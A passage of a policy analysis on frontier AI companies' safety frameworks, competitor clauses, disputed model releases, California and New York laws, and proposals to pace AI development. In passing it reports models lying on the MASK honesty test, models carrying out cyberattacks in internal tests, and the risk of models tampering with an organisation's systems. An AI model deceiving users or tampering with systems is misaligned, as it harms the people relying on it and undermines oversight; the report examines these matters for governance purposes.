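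Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators also concern the institute directly. One records whether a company answered its survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for the ban. If the reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade (2/10 × 1/6). No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed the statement, so that indicator can hardly explain the differences between their scores.

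The institute's views probably influenced the commentary more than the grades. If advocacy had driven the scoring, the companies that abandoned their promises to pause should have lost marks for their frameworks, Anthropic most of all, but Anthropic and Meta both gained marks. Their higher grades are good evidence that the reviewers found the new documents more detailed, but they are not a reliable guide to whether either company has become more or less likely to pause.

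## Has any company used its clause, and can anyone enforce the pledge?

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause, and nobody can enforce the Seoul pledge. In the disputed releases so far, companies read their own rules narrowly and did not cite a rival's actions as the reason. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will do so from January 2027, but companies still write their own frameworks and may change them.

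### Has anyone invoked a clause?

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment. It does not appear to have announced one, which is fairly good evidence that it has never formally used the clause. Rivals may still have influenced its decisions through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary reviews, which the promise to announce adjustments does not cover.

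The lack of announcements from the other companies is weaker evidence that they have not used their clauses. Google DeepMind never promised to disclose when it relied on its provisions about rivals. Meta's 2025 "uniquely enable" test applied automatically, so Meta did not need to invoke it.

During the sixteen months that Anthropic had its 2024 clause, it raised its safeguards by activating the ASL-3 protections. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still writes that the situation it fears, in which careless developers pull ahead of a careful one that has paused, "has not yet arisen".

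Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best place to look for a less formal use of the same reasoning, because the company must explain itself there if it relies on marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high. Neither of its two 2026 reports seems to do this. In February, according to METR (2026), Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. That is a claim about absolute risk, so it doesn't depend on a comparison with rivals.

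However, the claim was not well supported. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on a staff survey about the use of its models, but the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions.

The August report does discuss marginal risk, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, liked that it covered both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds given that other developers exist. But Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in absolute terms, and METR agreed, so Anthropic does not seem to have relied on the marginal estimate to go ahead, at least for that threat. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's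 *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributed the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models carried out during internal tests.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore limit what the public learns about a company's risks, even if the company never cites a rival as a reason for accepting them.

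The redactions matter because some of these judgements are close. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires the pace of progress to double, and its August report put the speed-up at less than 2x. Zinner reported that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97x. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

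In October, Anthropic warned potential investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But under paragraph IV of the Seoul text, a signatory that could not put adequate safety measures in place would have to stop.

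### Companies that bent their rules without citing a rival

The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories in early 2025, also tracks how companies apply their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three releases that the watchdog considers violations or evasions.

The clearest case is xAI's. In August 2025, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a model acting on its own, as coding models often do, arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control. xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the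 limit.

If the limit did cover coding models, this is the closest known case to a breach of the stopping pledge. xAI had signed at Seoul, set a threshold in advance and released a model that exceeded it. Outsiders could see the problem only because xAI had set a numerical threshold and published the model's score, which more cautious companies often do not.

OpenAI's case depends on the meaning of a rule in its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

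OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the requirement depended on an ability that the company had no robust way to measure.

Google's case concerns whether an update required new evaluations. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson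 later added that Google had run further tests confirming that the model was safe to launch.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation, a week later. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, which is plausible but unproven. The stronger complaint is that Google did not publish the additional evaluations, so nobody outside the company could check whether the large improvement in reasoning had brought more dangerous abilities.

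None of the three companies defended itself by pointing to a careless competitor. xAI had no competitor clause. OpenAI had one but did not use it. The clauses may have gone unused because it is easier to argue that a rule does not apply than to admit having relaxed it.

The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and no independent body has settled its allegations. Not every lapse is serious. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but judged the resulting risk minimal. Such disclosures are useful, but outsiders hear about these lapses only if the company decides to report them.

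### Companies that held back while rivals pressed on

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Its rivals had not agreed to restrict similar models. Under a strict version of the marginal argument, the restriction would have become pointless once a competitor offered the same abilities to everyone.

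But the restriction applied only to customers, and the Seoul pledge also covers development. SC Media reported that by August, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and that its staff were using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Withholding a model from the public may reduce misuse without slowing the AI race.

Anthropic's delay in November goes further, although reports differ on what it delayed. Johnson said the company postponed the general release of its latest model by six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model. Amodei's two main reasons were to better protect the model's weights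 and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up roughly half of it. The delay weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. It does not show that a company could stop for a year and remain competitive, and Anthropic chose the length itself.

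The statement about narrow leads also matters for Anthropic's policy. The company has met its threshold for automated AI research, so the policy might require a delay if the company had "clear evidence" of a lead. It can hardly have that evidence if its rivals are only a few months behind. The six-week delay therefore seems to have been voluntary.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier". During that time it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

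### What the laws can enforce

Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws make some of the companies' voluntary Seoul commitments legally binding, but they also keep the frameworks' flexibility.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

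The maximum penalty under SB 53 is also $1 million per violation. Gallagher contrasts this with OpenAI's valuation, which was $730 billion when she wrote. The fine is little more than a millionth of that. Publicity and legal costs might hurt a company more, but the fine alone would not outweigh the commercial gain from releasing a leading model early.

The European code of practice imposes similar duties on companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks.

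#### May a company cite its rivals?

Neither state law appears to stop a company from using a competitor clause. Both let the company decide the substance of its framework, so it could include such a clause and comply with the law by following it. The European code may be stricter, because its apparent allowance for comparisons with open models may cover only security.

A legal duty to follow the framework could make a competitor clause harder to abuse. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counted as the company's legal framework, the conditions in its competitor clause would become enforceable. But OpenAI addresses the Californian and European rules in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no competitor clause. On paper, this makes the legal document stricter about deployment than the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

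#### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, the law enforces the vague promises in the new framework but not the detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

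Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy should stay focused on the worst dangers, such as threats to human survival, while laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds. The company therefore handles legal requirements in other documents. This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, but it does not explain why the legal one should contain weaker duties about the risks that both cover.

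Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to pass. Anthropic also promises a third-party review of its voluntary policy about once a year, but the reviewer would check only whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, not whether its models were safe enough.

#### Can a law hold a company to a promise it has rewritten?

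None of the three sets of rules appears to do this. SB 53 lets a company make substantive changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul preamble has a similar condition. Anthropic published its February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy with a long explanation, so it would probably have met SB 53's requirement if that policy had been its legal framework.

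The Seoul text has no legal force, so a regulator could enforce paragraph IV only if the company's current framework contained the same duty, and the company could remove that duty before releasing the model. A company that changed its framework after the release would be more exposed to enforcement, because the old version applied at the time.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounting under a federal regulator's supervision. She acknowledges policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of legislation, but a weaker reason to let each company set the limit on its own risk, which a competitor clause lets it adjust.

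The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### Summits and accords since Seoul

Later summits did little to strengthen the pledge. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments issued a statement that took note of the earlier voluntary commitments, but they created no procedure for checking them. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, leading companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but these did not cover thresholds or stopping.

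The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer in subject, and its signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) had all signed the Seoul commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

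The accord is more specific than the Seoul text about who checks a company's work. But as Mascellino describes it, the accord has no thresholds and no promise to stop, so a company could pass every audit of its controls while running a model whose risk it would once have called intolerable. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

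### Proposals to slow down together

A rule would remove the companies' justification for competitor clauses only if it covered every developer able to build a dangerous model, required a minimum level of safety, and let somebody check compliance. The 2026 proposals partly meet these conditions.

The companies' own offers to slow down if others do are the weakest commitments, because each company can wait for the others and none can easily check what its rivals do inside their laboratories. Such an offer becomes useful only when somebody organises an agreement and inspections.

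In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

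Evaluators embedded in several companies could check whether a rival's safeguards were really inadequate. That would make it harder for a company to use its clause as an excuse, but would not give the rival a reason to improve.

Amodei's November proposals would do more. He outlined a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block risky training, and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. In June, he had already called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

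The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted on its own. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, so the gap may partly reflect caution about a new idea. The gap is also consistent with the argument that a company will accept more delay if its competitors must accept it too.

A law like this would remove most of the justification for competitor clauses among American companies. If a regulator could block a dangerous training run at any of them, a careful company could wait without losing its position, and no company could lower the standard for the others. The law would also have to limit the risk from released models, because slowing research would not stop a company from weakening its filters to match a rival's.

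Amodei wants the federal rules to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also thinks compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This position is clearer than Anthropic's earlier one. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill at all.

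The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a reason not to use a competitor clause, but Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. A catastrophe might also do more damage than any company could pay for.

Critics object from both directions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's idea of the safest practice is still "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to lead the field.

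No American law could bind developers in China, some of whom release models that anyone can download, so the companies' argument about misuse would still partly hold. Amodei responds to the broader worry about China by proposing tighter controls on chips, and says the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is that large, there is also less reason to relax safeguards now because of Chinese competitors.

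The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach most of the developers that companies cite as rivals.

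The compact would remove the reason for competitor clauses only if governments agreed on a common limit and on what to do when a company exceeded it. Neither is among the announced topics. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact contains only principles, it could have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, with governments rather than companies as signatories.
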